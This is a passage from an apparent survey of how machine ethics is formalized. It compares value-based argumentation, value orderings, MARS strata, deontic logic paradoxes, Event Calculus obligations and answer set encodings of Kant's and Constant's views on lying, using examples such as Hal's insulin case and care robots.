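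Now suppose that Hal can replace the insulin he takes, so Carla loses nothing. The argument for taking and replacing it also promotes property, and it attacks the argument that he should leave the insulin because it is hers. Both audiences now accept that Hal should take it, even though one still puts property first. People who rank values differently can therefore agree about what to do, and a programmer who asked only for their rankings would not find this out.

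In a third version, Hal can't replace the insulin, and Carla has only enough for herself. This adds the argument that Hal should leave the insulin because Carla will die without it. This argument and the argument from Hal's own need both promote life, so each defeats the other.

| Version | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|
| Hal needs the insulin and Carla owns it | take | leave |
| Hal can also replace it | take | take |
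| Hal can't replace it, and Carla needs it too | either | leave |

"Either" means the program has two answer sets, one in which Hal takes the insulin and one in which he leaves it, because ranking life first doesn't help to choose between two lives.

### Transition systems labelled with values

Somebody has to supply the arguments and attacks. Bench-Capon's answer is to generate most of them from a transition system, which is a diagram of the possible states of the world and the combinations of actions that lead from one to another. Each transition carries a label for each value:

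$$\delta(q, q', v) \in \{+, -, =\}$$

The label shows whether moving from state $q$ to state $q'$ promotes the value $v$, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. If Hal takes the insulin, the transition has a plus for his life and a minus for property. A plus yields an argument for the action, and a minus one against it. The program then works through a list of standard critical questions to find counterarguments.

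Bench-Capon compares ways of building an agent on such a diagram, using the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each can work, which demotes pleasure, or play, which promotes it. Anyone who played has no food in winter and has to ask a worker, who can give away the surplus or feast on it. If both played, they die because neither has food to share.

For a deontological agent, the designer deletes the transitions for forbidden actions, such as playing in summer. This is simple, and Bench-Capon thinks it is adequate for small, well-defined problems such as those in electronic marketplaces, where a designer can foresee every situation. But the agent then can't break a rule even when it should. With theft deleted from his diagram, for example, Hal would die even if Carla had plenty of insulin. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue in *Rules are Made to be Broken* that agents must be able to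 violate norms to cope with unexpected situations.

A consequentialist agent searches ahead through the diagram, as a chess program does, and scores the states it finds. This method can handle much larger problems, provided the diagram is complete. If the grasshopper has a gun that the diagram omits, the ant will refuse to give her food without foreseeing that the grasshopper will shoot.

The third agent uses value-based argumentation, which Bench-Capon presents as an implementation of virtue ethics. He treats virtues and vices as preferences between needs, and takes those needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. An agent is selfish if it prefers its own higher-level need to someone else's more basic one, and altruistic if it does the reverse. He recommends this design for situations too ill-defined for a designer to foresee,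 because the agent can accept arguments from others. For example, the grasshopper can tell the ant about the gun, and the ant can weigh that argument along with the others.

That advantage seems to come more from listening to others than from virtue ethics, since a consequentialist agent could also add the gun to its diagram once it knew, though Bench-Capon thinks such adaptability is far harder to build. He argues more convincingly that argumentation makes an agent's choices easier to explain. Suppose a chess program settles for a safe draw when its team needs a win. If it chose by argumentation, people can see that it ranked its own record above the good of the team. In a consequentialist program, the same fault may be hard to find in a complicated scoring function. He admits that all of these agents embody thin versions of the theories, because the ethics belongs to the designer and the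 agent only has to behave well.

### Sergot's objection

Marek Sergot, who devised the Event Calculus with Robert Kowalski, discussed Hal's case in 2016 at a seminar on artificial morality in Dagstuhl, Germany. *Engineering Moral Agents* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2016) describes the seminar, which brought together moral philosophers and AI researchers. According to *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), Sergot held that argumentation does not represent the case well and does not scale.

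They report his verdict without his reasons, but the example suggests some. Each argument above promotes a single value, but taking the insulin saves one life, endangers another and violates a property right. The arguments are also about particular people, so if ten diabetics need the same dose, the framework has ten arguments from need and 90 attacks between them. Even for an audience that puts life first, the program returns ten answer sets.

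Sergot's alternative, which he implemented in answer set programming, uses defeasible conditional imperatives. A conditional imperative is a command that applies when some condition holds, and it is defeasible if another command can override it. One could write Hal's case like this, with later commands overriding earlier ones where they conflict:

1. Do not take what belongs to someone else.
2. If you will die without something, take it.
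3. If taking it would endanger someone else's life, leave it.

None of these commands mentions Hal or Carla, so the same three cover ten diabetics or a hundred. They give a definite answer when Carla needs the insulin herself, because a programmer has decided that Hal may not save himself at her expense. They contain no values, so the commands are ranked instead, which has its own difficulties. Hansen writes in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* that an agent whose norms conflict can at best follow as large a compatible subset of them as possible, and that logicians have struggled to say formally how priorities should select that subset.

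Bench-Capon's 2019 paper partly answers Sergot's objection without mentioning it. If a program generates the arguments, nobody has to write 90 attacks by hand. But the transition system grows quickly because it covers every combination of choices. Twenty agents with two options each have more than a million joint actions in a single state, so Sergot's concern about scale applies there instead. Argumentation does keep the reason for each priority. If a community values property above life, a programmer can change one ranking, whereas with imperatives the programmer has to work out which commands the old ranking had justified.

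### Preferences from a partial order

Gervois and colleagues derive a preference between actions directly from a ranking of values, without using arguments. The ranking is a strict partial order, so it need not rank every pair of values. It is asymmetric, meaning two values can't outrank each other, and transitive, meaning that if value A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C.

Let $o_x$ be the score of action $o$ on value $x$, and let $x \succ_m y$ mean that value $x$ outranks value $y$. Then $o$ is ethically preferable to $o'$, written $o \succ_e o'$, if and only if:

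$$\exists x\,(o_x > o'_x)\ \wedge\ \forall y\,\big[\,o_y \ge o'_y\ \vee\ \exists x'\,(x' \succ_m y\ \wedge\ o_{x'} > o'_{x'})\,\big]$$

In words, $o$ must do better on at least one value, and for every value on which $o$ does worse, it must do better on another value that outranks that one. In the doctor's case, treating the patient scores 10 for life and 0 for pleasure, while distributing chocolates scores 0 for life and 11 for pleasure. If life outranks pleasure, treating the patient is preferable however many patients would like a chocolate.

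The formula still uses numbers, but it never compares scores across values. Only the order of the scores within each value matters, so a life can score 10 or 10,000 without changing the verdict. If no value outranks any other, the formula reduces to the Pareto principle, under which one action beats another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none. If the ranking is complete, the formula orders actions as a dictionary orders words, with the top value as the first letter.

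An agent needs these preferences to be consistent. Gervois and colleagues prove that the relation is asymmetric, meaning that no two actions are each preferable to the other. Suppose $o$ and $o'$ were each preferable to the other. Among the values on which $o$ does better, let $z$ be one that no other outranks. Because $o'$ is preferable to $o$, it must do better on some value $y$ above $z$. Because $o$ is also preferable to $o'$, it must do better on some value above $y$. By transitivity, that value outranks $z$, which contradicts the choice of $z$.

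They also prove that the relation is transitive. A shorter version of the proof begins by assuming that $o \succ_e o'$ and $o' \succ_e o''$.

1. Consider any value $y$ on which $o$ does worse than $o''$. Then $o$ does worse than $o'$ on $y$, or $o'$ does worse than $o''$.
2. Either way, the formula guarantees a value above $y$ on which the preferable action of that pair does better.
3. So there are values above $y$ on which at least one of the two pairs differs. Take a highest one, $z$.
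4. On $z$, $o$ can't do worse than $o'$, and $o'$ can't do worse than $o''$, because the formula would then require a still higher value on which that pair differs.
5. At least one of the pairs differs on $z$, so $o$ does better than $o''$ there, and $z$ outranks $y$.

Applying steps 3 to 5 to all the values, instead of only those above $y$, shows that $o$ does better than $o''$ on at least one value. Both conditions hold, so $o \succ_e o''$.

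Gervois and colleagues did not design the relation to resolve every decision, so it may leave a choice open. In the medical dilemma, Alpha is the best treatment if avoiding deaths outranks curing people, and Gamma is the best if curing people outranks avoiding deaths. Without a ranking, no treatment is preferable to another and all three remain. Beta, which no set of weights selected, is therefore available only to a doctor who does not rank the two values.

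### Values in strata

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), which sorts values into layers called strata. Any value in a higher stratum is more important than every value in a lower one. Each action has an impact of 1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it demotes and 0 on any other.

Badea offers several ways to compare actions. The Global Maximum Model compares actions by the most important value on which they differ. The Additive Model adds up an action's impacts within each stratum and compares the totals from the top down, stopping at the first difference. A weighted version can give values in the same stratum different weights.

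In Badea's treatment of Hal's case, each person's life is a separate value:

| | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top stratum, Carla's life in the next and property at the bottom, so he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top stratum. Under the Additive Model, each action then totals 0 in that stratum and property breaks the tie, so he leaves the insulin. With the same egalitarian ranking, value-based argumentation and the partial order both allow either action.

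Property, as a lesser value, can reasonably break the tie if the two lives are equally important. If they are incomparable, the zero comes only from adding 1 and −1 and doesn't show that the two sides balance. Badea says that values in the same stratum needn't be equally important, but the Additive Model treats them as if they were. The Global Maximum Model doesn't solve this problem either. Badea intends it for complete rankings, and for the egalitarian Hal its formula ranks each action above the other, which leaves no action to choose.

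Strata also can't represent every partial order. Suppose a hospital ranks honesty above comfort but can't rank privacy against either. Privacy would have to share a stratum with honesty and also with comfort, which would put honesty and comfort in the same stratum. The formula Gervois and colleagues use can represent this ranking.

Badea tried MARS on examples from other systems and found that it could reproduce their results with a suitable choice of model. This shows that MARS is flexible, but it is weak evidence that it would be right about a new case, where nobody knows in advance which verdict the model should produce.

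### One high value against many lower ones

A care robot might, for example, be able to call an ambulance for a patient with chest pain. Calling promotes his life but demotes his comfort, his privacy, his savings and his wish to stay at home. Doing nothing has the opposite effects. If life has its own stratum above the other four values, MARS calls the ambulance, and it would do so even if there were forty lower values. If a programmer puts all five values in one stratum, calling totals −3 and doing nothing totals 3, so the patient stays at home and the chocolate problem recurs within the stratum.

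The partial order also favours the ambulance, as long as life outranks each of the other four values. If the programmer does not rank privacy against life, neither action is preferable to the other.

Both methods therefore stop many small goods from outweighing a life, but they also let a tiny gain for a higher value outweigh any loss to lower ones. With the partial order, a one-in-a-million improvement in the patient's chance of survival would justify calling an ambulance for every cough. The problem is harder to see in MARS, because somebody first has to decide whether such an improvement counts as promoting life. If it does, MARS treats it the same as a certain rescue.

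An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, and Gervois and colleagues mention methods with thresholds among those they are studying. But thresholds can make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the robot ignores differences in survival of less than one percentage point and lets comfort decide instead:

| Option | Chance of survival | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 99.0% | low |
| Home with a nurse | 98.4% | medium |
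| Home alone | 97.8% | high |

Home with a nurse ranks above hospital, and home alone ranks above home with a nurse, because each step lowers survival by only 0.6 percentage points. But hospital ranks above home alone, because the difference between them is 1.2 points, so the ranking is circular. A fixed minimum for each value, like those *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* recommended in 2025, avoids this problem. If survival must be at least 98%, the robot rules out home alone and picks home with a nurse, the more comfortable of the two remaining options.

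### Rankings that differ between people and contexts

A robot that serves several people may have to act on several rankings at once. Suppose a patient, his daughter and his nurse rank three values as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | privacy | independence | health |
| Daughter | health | privacy | independence |
| Nurse | independence | health | privacy |

By two votes to one they rank privacy above independence, independence above health, and health above privacy. The majority ranking is a circle, so it is not a partial order and the proofs above no longer apply. If the robot has three possible actions, each serving only a different one of these values, the formula makes each action better than one of the other two and worse than the other. Gervois and colleagues give a similar example with four values, where two actions are each preferable to the other.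 They point out that someone could exploit an agent with circular preferences by charging it a little for each swap.

The robot could instead use only the comparisons that everybody accepts. These always form a strict partial order, so its preferences will be consistent. In this family, though, no comparison is unanimous, so the robot is left with only the Pareto principle. Value-based argumentation can sometimes do better, because it requires agreement about arguments rather than rankings. When Hal could replace the insulin, both audiences accepted that he should take it, although they had no ranking in common.

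The 2026 algorithm by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learns separate weights for each group of like-minded people, much as value-based argumentation gives each audience its own ranking of values. Because the groups have weights and not only rankings, enough of a minor good can outweigh a major one. Both approaches assume broad agreement on what each value means, since in value-based argumentation all audiences share the same arguments and differ only in how they rank the values. If a patient and his daughter disagree about whether a bedroom camera protects or violates his dignity, no choice of audience can represent their dispute, because it is about what dignity means rather than how it ranks.

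Rankings can also change with the situation. Badea suggests using different weights in different circumstances, since the importance of a moral consideration may depend on context. In the argumentation program, a programmer can attach a condition to a preference:

```
prefers(health, privacy) :- emergency.
prefers(privacy, health) :- visitors_present.
```

These lines work until the patient collapses in front of visitors. The program then derives that health is preferred to privacy and that privacy is preferred to health, so no attack between an argument from health and an argument from privacy succeeds. It accepts both that the robot should tell the visitors about his heart condition and that it should say nothing. To prevent this, the programmer has to decide whether the collapse or the presence of visitors takes priority.

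## Rules: obligations, exceptions and conflicts

A rule-based encoding can do without any ranking of values, and its simplest form is a flat ban. With simpler names, the ban on killing that Berreby and colleagues use needs only one line besides the default that permits whatever the program cannot prove to be forbidden:

```
forbidden(A) :- action(A), consequence(A, killing).
```

The program forbids an action if the causal trace lists a killing among the action's consequences, regardless of how many people die or which group they belong to.

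In the medical dilemma, every treatment kills some patients, so the ban forbids all three. Replacing helpfulness with a right to life makes no difference, because the rule does not depend on the theory of the good. The doctor has to give one of the treatments, but the rule gives her no basis for choosing. It would also forbid a vaccination campaign that saved a million people and killed one.

Berreby and colleagues cite two precedents for the rule: the biblical commandment against killing and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva, in which doctors promise "the utmost respect for human life". The encoding is closer to the commandment, because a doctor could arguably keep the Geneva promise while giving a risky treatment to a patient who understands the risk and wants it.

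Real codes of conduct also contain duties to act. If the hospital requires the doctor to give one of the three treatments, she can't fulfil that duty without doing something forbidden. Hospitals can write such codes, but the standard logic of obligation treats them as contradictory.

### Why standard deontic logic rules out conflicts

Besides the operator $O$ for obligation, standard deontic logic adds one rule and two axioms to classical logic:

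- Necessitation: if $p$ is a logical truth, so is $O\,p$.
- Axiom K: $O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (O\,p \rightarrow O\,q)$
- Axiom D: $O\,p \rightarrow \neg O\,\neg p$

Under axiom K, if an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if a nurse ought to make sure that whenever she gives a drug she records it, and she ought to give the drug, then she ought to record it. Under axiom D, whatever is obligatory is permitted.

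Suppose a care robot has promised an old man not to tell his daughter about his falls, and has promised the daughter that it will tell her about every fall. He falls. If $t$ means that the robot tells her, and both promises bind, then $O\,t$ and $O\,\neg t$ are both true. But by axiom D, $O\,t$ implies $\neg O\,\neg t$, which contradicts $O\,\neg t$.

Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction but leaves a worse problem. For any statement $q$ at all:

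1. $t \rightarrow (\neg t \rightarrow q)$ is a logical truth.
2. By necessitation, $O(t \rightarrow (\neg t \rightarrow q))$.
3. By axiom K and $O\,t$, it follows that $O(\neg t \rightarrow q)$.
4. By axiom K and $O\,\neg t$, it follows that $O\,q$.

In standard deontic logic, a robot obliged to keep two incompatible promises is also obliged to do everything else, including flooding the kitchen. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion, and they count a deontic logic as tolerating conflicts only if it blocks the inference. One can defend the standard system by denying that both promises are really binding, but that is an ethical claim, which a programmer may not want the logic to settle.

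### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the standard system also goes wrong in cases where no duties seem to conflict. These cases involve contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once someone has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version in which you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. Let $k$ mean that you keep the promise and $a$ that you apologise on Saturday.

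| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You ought to keep your promise. | $O\,k$ |
| 2 | It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise. | $O(k \rightarrow \neg a)$ |
| 3 | If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise. | $\neg k \rightarrow O\,a$ |
| 4 | You don't keep it. | $\neg k$ |

Sentences 1 and 2 yield $O\,\neg a$ by axiom K, and sentences 3 and 4 yield $O\,a$ by ordinary logic. Axiom D makes the two results contradictory, although breaking a promise and owing an apology involves no contradiction.

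Rewriting sentence 3 as $O(\neg k \rightarrow a)$, so that it has the same form as sentence 2, removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from $O\,k$ alone. In an ideal world nobody breaks the promise, so any statement about what happens if you break it is trivially true there. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if you break the promise, you burn down your friend's house.

If sentence 2 is written as $k \rightarrow O\,\neg a$ instead, it follows from $\neg k$ alone, because a classical "if" with a false condition is always true. The system also still derives $O(k \wedge a)$, the "pragmatic oddity" that you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it.

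### Conditional obligation

A popular solution is to make conditional obligation a basic notion. Dyadic deontic logic uses a two-place operator, $O(q \mid p)$, which means that $q$ is obligatory given $p$. The usual interpretation ranks possible worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal worlds and the rest. $O(q \mid p)$ is true if $q$ holds in the best of the worlds where $p$ holds.

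The story needs only four kinds of world:

| Rank | Promise | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Best | kept | no |
| Second | kept | yes |
| Third | broken | yes |
| Worst | broken | no |

You keep the promise in the best world, so you ought to keep it. You don't apologise in the best world where you keep it, so $O(\neg a \mid k)$ is true, and you do apologise in the best world where you break it, so $O(a \mid \neg k)$ is also true. All of this can hold even if you actually break the promise. The duty to commit arson no longer follows, since the best worlds where you break the promise contain no arson.

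An agent has to derive duties it can act on from conditional obligations. Suppose you promised to help someone on Friday, and you ought to apologise if you don't keep that promise ($O(a \mid \neg k)$). On Wednesday you decide not to help. If the conditional obligation and the fact that you won't keep your promise were enough to give you a duty to apologise, you would already owe an apology on Wednesday, when you could still help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against a system by Carmo and Jones, in which your decision to break the promise replaces your actual duty to help with a duty to apologise. That would make duties too easy to escape. The philosopher Decew held that the condition must be settled before the duty follows, and here it isn't settled until Friday is over.

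### Obligations that begin and end

The Event Calculus can represent this directly if a programmer treats an obligation as a fluent. Making a promise initiates it, and keeping the promise terminates it. An automatic event can deal with the deadline:

```
act(promise).                  act(help).
effect(promise, owed(help)).   effect(help, neg(owed(help))).

auto(breach).
prec(owed(help), breach).      prec(late, breach).
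effect(breach, neg(owed(help))).
effect(breach, owed(apology)).
```

Suppose a robot makes the promise at time 0 and a clock makes `late` true at time 4. Using the 2017 axioms:

| Time | Robot helps at time 2 | Robot never helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | owes help | owes help |
| 3 | owes nothing | owes help |
| 4 | owes nothing | owes help, and the breach occurs |
| 5 onwards | owes nothing | owes an apology |

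The robot is never obliged both to help and to apologize. Deciding on Wednesday not to help does not change its obligations, because the program does not represent decisions as events.

The encoding has some traps. In the 2017 axioms, an action's effects don't depend on who performs it, so if a nurse performs `help`, the robot's promise counts as kept. To prevent this, a programmer can include the agent's name in the action. Some duties also outlast their deadlines, as with an overdue library book. Deleting the line in which the breach ends the duty to help seems to take care of this, but the breach then recurs at every step and creates the duty to apologise afresh. The robot could apologise all day without clearing its debt until it had actually helped. (Some people may think this is how it should be.)

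In addition, the program treats `owed(help)` as only a name, so it can record that the robot owes both telling and not telling without detecting a conflict. It also can't infer that someone who owes two visits owes the first of them.

Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, give obligations more logical content. Their main practical aim is to specify legal contracts precisely enough for a computer to reason about them. They link each situation $s$ to a set of deontic alternatives, situations in which everything obligatory in $s$ is true. If $\text{Alt}(s',s)$ means that $s'$ is an alternative to $s$, their definition is:

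$$\text{Oblg}(\phi, s) \ \equiv\ \forall s'\,\big(\text{Alt}(s',s) \rightarrow \phi \text{ holds in } s'\big)$$

This approach also uses ideal worlds, but actions change which worlds are ideal. In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to have it locked again. The new ideal worlds are those that some action could reach from the old ones and in which the door is locked. The door ought to be locked because it is locked in every ideal world, even though it is actually unlocked. Locking it creates a duty to notify the manager, and notifying the manager is meant to end that duty. An ordinary action, such as walking to the door, also happens in the ideal worlds.

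They state that an action of the right kind creates a duty, which lasts until something fulfils it. Their clause for ending a duty does not work. It keeps only the alternatives in which the content of the duty is false, but notifying the manager makes the content true in every alternative. No alternatives are left, and by the definition above everything is then obligatory. The proof assumes that an alternative exists, so it does not cover this case. If some alternatives did remain, the agent would have a duty not to have notified the manager. The clause also excludes actions that create duties of their own, so it does not let locking the door discharge the duty to lock it.

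Releasing a duty should leave some alternative situations in which its content is true and others in which it is false, so that neither the content nor its negation is obligatory. The Event Calculus version avoids this difficulty because it treats a discharged duty as a fluent that no longer holds. Kalala and colleagues leave violations, and the duties that follow from them, to future work.

### Lying to a murderer

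The rules so far specify what triggers a duty and what discharges it, but many duties also have exceptions. A classic example is the dispute between Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant over whether one may lie to a killer who asks where his victim is hiding. Kant held that one must always tell the truth. Constant replied that moral principles vary in generality, and that one should apply the most specific principle that fits the situation. The general principle is to tell the truth, but a more specific one is that nobody owes the truth to a person who doesn't deserve it.

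*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) presents answer set programs for both positions and for a third, which Ganascia takes from Aristotle, in which an agent chooses the least unjust action. In all three, the agent has to answer the question.

By default, the Aristotelian program treats lying and murder as worse than anything else, so each counts as worse than the other. In half the answer sets the agent tells the truth, which leads to the murder, and in the other half it lies. Adding a line that declares a lie better than a murder removes the answer sets in which the agent tells the truth. But the programmer has to supply this preference, and Ganascia notes that nothing in the program justifies it.

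His Kantian program has no preferences or consequences. Simplified, its main lines are:

```
maxim(P, lie) :- person(P), maxim(i, lie).
untrusted(P)  :- maxim(P, lie).
trusted(P)    :- person(P), not untrusted(P).
ideal_world   :- trusted(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

If I adopt lying as my maxim, everybody else may do the same. Nobody is then trustworthy, so there is no ideal world, and the constraint in the last line eliminates the answer set, leaving truth-telling as the only possible maxim. (The printed program has a "not" in the fourth line that would reverse this result, so the version here follows Ganascia's explanation.) The program allows for individual liars. If Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder, only he is untrusted. But I can't accept a right to lie as a rule for myself.

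Constant's program needs an extra argument. Kant's version of `tell` records who speaks and what he says, because Ganascia reads Kant as treating speech as a public act. Constant treats it as communication between particular people, so his version also records the listener. Without a listener, there would be no way to state the exception. With simpler names, the rules are:

```
principle(tell(truth,Q)) :- asks(Q), not undeserving(Q).
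principle(tell(lie,Q))   :- asks(Q), undeserving(Q).
undeserving(Q) :- worst(tell(truth,Q), C), worse(C, tell(lie,Q)).
```

The first line is the ban on lying, now written as a default. The third line states the exception: a listener doesn't deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie. For an ordinary question, the program can't derive that the listener is undeserving, so it tells the truth. Adding the fact that the truth will lead to a murder puts the lie in every answer set, without any change to the rules.

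Ganascia points out that this works without an explicit statement that lying is better than giving the friend away. But it still relies on the earlier default that murder is worse than anything it hasn't been declared better than. The same default made lying worse than murder, but the exception never checks the comparison in that direction. If a programmer uses the same kind of default to mark embarrassment as bad, the program will lie to anyone who asks an embarrassing question. To stop it, somebody has to declare that embarrassment is better than a lie, which is the sort of preference the program was supposed to avoid.

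The program also defines whether a person deserves the truth by what would happen if they heard it. It therefore classifies an innocent neighbour who would repeat the answer within the murderer's hearing as undeserving, just like the murderer. Lying to the neighbour may be right, but not because he doesn't deserve the truth.

### Priorities between rules

Under Constant's exception, the duty to tell the truth no longer applies. In other cases, two duties apply and an agent can't fulfil both. The philosopher W. D. Ross called such duties prima facie duties: each is binding unless a stronger one outweighs it. Dyoub and colleagues describe several programs based on this idea, including MedEthEx and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication. Both programs give each duty a weight and add up how well each action satisfies the duties.

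A ranking can replace the weights, as in Sergot's imperatives. Two lines are enough to apply one:

```
binding(R) :- applies(R), not beaten(R).
beaten(R)  :- applies(R), binding(Q), conflict(Q,R), above(Q,R).
```

A rule is binding unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked binding rule. Suppose that at noon a robot has three duties, ranked from highest to lowest: stay with a patient who has just fallen, fetch medicine from a pharmacy, and charge its battery at a dock beside the patient's bed. The robot can stay and charge at the same time, but it can't do either while fetching the medicine. The duty to stay overrides the duty to fetch, and the duty to charge remains binding because the only higher-ranked rule it conflicts with is not binding. If the second line used `applies(Q)` instead of `binding(Q)`, the duty to fetch would still override the duty to charge, and the robot would leave its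 battery uncharged because of an errand it wasn't going to run.

A fixed ranking is easy to check, but it will sometimes be wrong. Fetching medicine may be more important than staying with a patient who is unhurt and has a nurse with him. The programmer can attach conditions to the ranking:

```
above(stay, fetch) :- alone(patient).
above(fetch, stay) :- urgent(medicine).
```

If the patient is alone and the medicine is urgent, each duty ranks above the other. The program then has two answer sets, one for each duty, and the robot needs some other way to choose. If three duties all conflict and their priorities form a cycle, the program has no answer set and so produces no verdicts.

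Constant's preference for the more specific principle would save a programmer from writing such lines, but it works only when one rule's conditions include the other's. It puts "don't tell a murderer where his victim is" ahead of "tell people the truth", for example. It can't settle the conflict between "keep patients' secrets" and "answer doctors' questions" when a doctor asks about a patient's secret, because neither rule is more specific than the other.

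Some systems rank duties in a way that nobody chose. In the framework of Kalala and colleagues, when an action creates a duty, the new alternatives are situations in which the content of that duty is true, so any opposite duty the agent already had disappears. An agent that has promised one person to lock a door could therefore escape that duty by promising someone else to leave it open.

### What an overridden duty leaves behind

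Ross thought that somebody who rightly breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress should still make it up to the person he let down. One more line would add this to the ranking program:

```
owed(amends(R)) :- beaten(R).
```

On this view, a programmer's choice between an exception and a priority matters even when both give the same verdict. Suppose a robot has promised to read to a patient at four o'clock, and at four another patient falls. If the rule about promises has the condition "unless there is an emergency", the rule doesn't apply, and the robot owes the first patient nothing. If the rule applies but a duty to help in emergencies overrides it, the robot owes the first patient an explanation and perhaps a reading at five.

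A priority between rules seems closer to what people believe about promises. An exception seems closer to what they believe about the murderer at the door, because hardly anyone thinks that the person who lied to him should make amends. A test that checks only which action the program permits can't distinguish the two encodings.

Defeating a duty is also different from violating it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction in discussing Bonevac's non-monotonic solution to Chisholm's paradox. Once you have broken your promise, Bonevac's system derives that you should apologise and no longer derives that you shouldn't. This removes the contradiction, but it treats the duty not to apologise as cancelled. According to the Encyclopedia, that duty still applies, and you violate it if you apologise. The distinction matters when a robot has to explain its actions, because citing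 a more important duty is an excuse, while saying that it failed to do what it should have done is an admission of fault.

### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Programmers can add exceptions and priorities one at a time. Moral particularists doubt that this process could ever produce a correct set of rules. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Whether a fact counts for or against an action depends on the other facts of the case.
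2. There is no limit to which other facts can matter.
3. A rule that mentions only finitely many facts will therefore give the wrong verdict in some possible case.
4. Adding an exception for that case produces another finite rule, which has the same fault.

For example, a robot shouldn't reveal a patient's secret, except in an emergency. But the patient may have refused treatment in advance for exactly this emergency. He may have refused under pressure from his family, but he may also have confirmed the refusal later, when they weren't there. Each new fact reverses the verdict, and there seems to be no reason why the list should end.

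A generalist can deny the first premise for at least some facts. For example, if an action involves torturing a child for fun, that seems to count against it whatever else is true. This preserves a few rules, but a care robot will seldom need them.

Ganascia suggests that default rules could reconcile the two camps. A programmer can keep the general rule against lying and add justified exceptions without knowing them all in advance. This answers the complaint that an unfinished list is useless, since people rely on unfinished lists too. But it doesn't enable the robot to recognize when a case belongs on the list. If nobody has written the exception about advance refusals, the robot reveals the secret just as it would in any other emergency. The program may even lack a predicate for advance refusals, and then the robot can't represent the fact that makes this case different.

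John Hooker argues in a short paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024) that defaults are unnecessary. He gives an agent rules of the form "if conditions $C$ hold for agent $x$, then $x$ does $A$". An ethical principle, such as his test of whether everyone with the same reasons could act on them, evaluates the action together with its conditions. "Lie when it is convenient" and "lie to a murderer to protect his victim" are therefore different rules, and one may pass the test while the other fails. The apparent exception to a rule against lying is already part of the second rule's conditions. Hooker adds that non-monotonic logic describes a process of reasoning, whereas an ethical test only has to state the outcome.

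This reply to the particularist is better than it may appear, because Hooker needs only the conditions on which this agent actually acts, not a complete list of the exceptions to the duty of truthfulness. A programmed agent has finitely many such conditions. But a rule that passes the test can still give the wrong result in an unusual case that meets its conditions. The rule "reveal a secret in an emergency" might pass because it works well in general, and the robot would still reveal the secret of the patient who had refused treatment.

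The robot also relies on defaults when it applies the rule. Its programmer could add the condition "and the patient has not refused treatment in advance", but the robot can rarely prove that no refusal exists. In practice it will check the records, find nothing and go ahead, which is negation as failure. Hooker's argument shows that evaluating a rule doesn't require non-monotonic logic, but a robot that acts on the rule with incomplete information still has to decide what to assume about the missing facts.

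## Kant's principles as formal tests

Hooker's argument relies on a test for rules that doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. Immanuel Kant proposed one, the categorical imperative, in 1785. He stated it in several ways, and researchers have expressed two of them in formal logic. The Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on a maxim (a policy of acting for a purpose) that they can also will to become a universal law. The Formula of Humanity requires them to treat everyone as an end, never merely as a means.

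To apply the Formula of Universal Law, an agent imagines a world in which everyone acts on her maxim and asks whether she could act on it there without contradiction. The test isn't about what she would like other people to do.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Suppose Karli wants to travel but has no money. She could borrow some from her friend Jan by promising to repay it, though she has no intention of doing so. Kant thought this maxim fails, but philosophers disagree about where the contradiction lies. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, distinguishes three readings:

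- On the logical reading, the action becomes impossible. If everybody made false promises, the practice of promising would die out, and Karli could not make one.
- On the teleological reading, the universal practice conflicts with purposes that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness.
- On the practical reading, the action no longer achieves its purpose. Jan would not believe Karli in a world where everyone who needed money made false promises.

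It is hard to rule out violence on the logical reading, because violence doesn't depend on any convention. Lavanya Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, discusses a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this. But the maxim fails on the practical reading, because her own mother might have killed her as a baby, and she has to be alive to sleep. The maxim can also fail on the teleological reading, but only if we assume that people have built-in purposes. Olson and Singh both adopt the practical reading, which they take from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard.

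### Olson's logic

Olson writes a maxim as $\text{For}(\phi,\psi)$, which means doing $\phi$ for the purpose $\psi$. Karli's maxim is:

$$M = \text{For}\big(\text{Does}(karli, falsePromise(jan)),\ \text{HasTravelMoney}(karli)\big)$$

To universalize it, the logic replaces names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone". Anyone named only in the action becomes "someone", since otherwise the whole world would have to lie to Jan. The result, $UL(M)$, is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody:

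$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Wills}(x,\text{HasTravelMoney}(x)) \rightarrow \exists y\ \text{Does}(x, falsePromise(y))\big)$$

Six rules govern willing and causing. The sign $\vdash$ means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left.

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
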